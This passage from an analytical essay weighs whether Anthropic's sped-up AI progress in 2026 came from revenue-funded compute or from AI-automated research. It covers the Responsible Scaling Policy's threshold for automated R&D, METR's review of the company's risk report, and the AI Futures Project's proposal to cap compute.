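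How much of the chips' contribution to credit to the revenue loop depends on where the chips came from. If Anthropic bought them with growing sales, the revenue loop funded them, and the research loop would have been much weaker without it. If investors paid for them because they expected automated research, the research loop attracted its own funding. If Anthropic diverted them from serving customers, it gave up sales and weakened the revenue loop. Sales covered about 92% of Anthropic's compute expense in the first half of 2026, so buying chips with sales revenue was probably the most common case.

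The acceleration came from the research loop, along with whatever one-off gains Mythos Preview contained. Anthropic's revenue grew about as fast in 2025 as in 2026, so the revenue loop was already running at close to its present pace before October 2025. The research loop and Mythos Preview increased how much researchers could do with their chips, and the revenue loop made it possible to follow that increase with more chips.

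Whether the acceleration came from more compute or from AI-automated research also affects Anthropic's safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI helped much. The acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research, "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". Anthropic warned in its filing that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

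If progress has doubled and AI accounts for the full 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, which is close to the threshold given the uncertainty. If AI accounts for only Tadepalli's 44%, it has raised the pace to 1.44 times the old one, and Anthropic could argue that extra compute caused much of the remaining increase. But the company would have had no use for that much extra compute without AI, so a rule meant to detect automated research should probably count the increase from compute too.

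Tadepalli's explanation is encouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI progress, because limits on compute work better the more the acceleration depends on chips. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the compute that companies use for research and training. In the simplest case, holding experiment compute to its old path would cut the speed of software research from 2.5 to 1.66 times the old pace, and overall progress from 2.0 to about 1.4 times. If experiment compute increased less, as the accounts suggest, the same cap would slow progress less.
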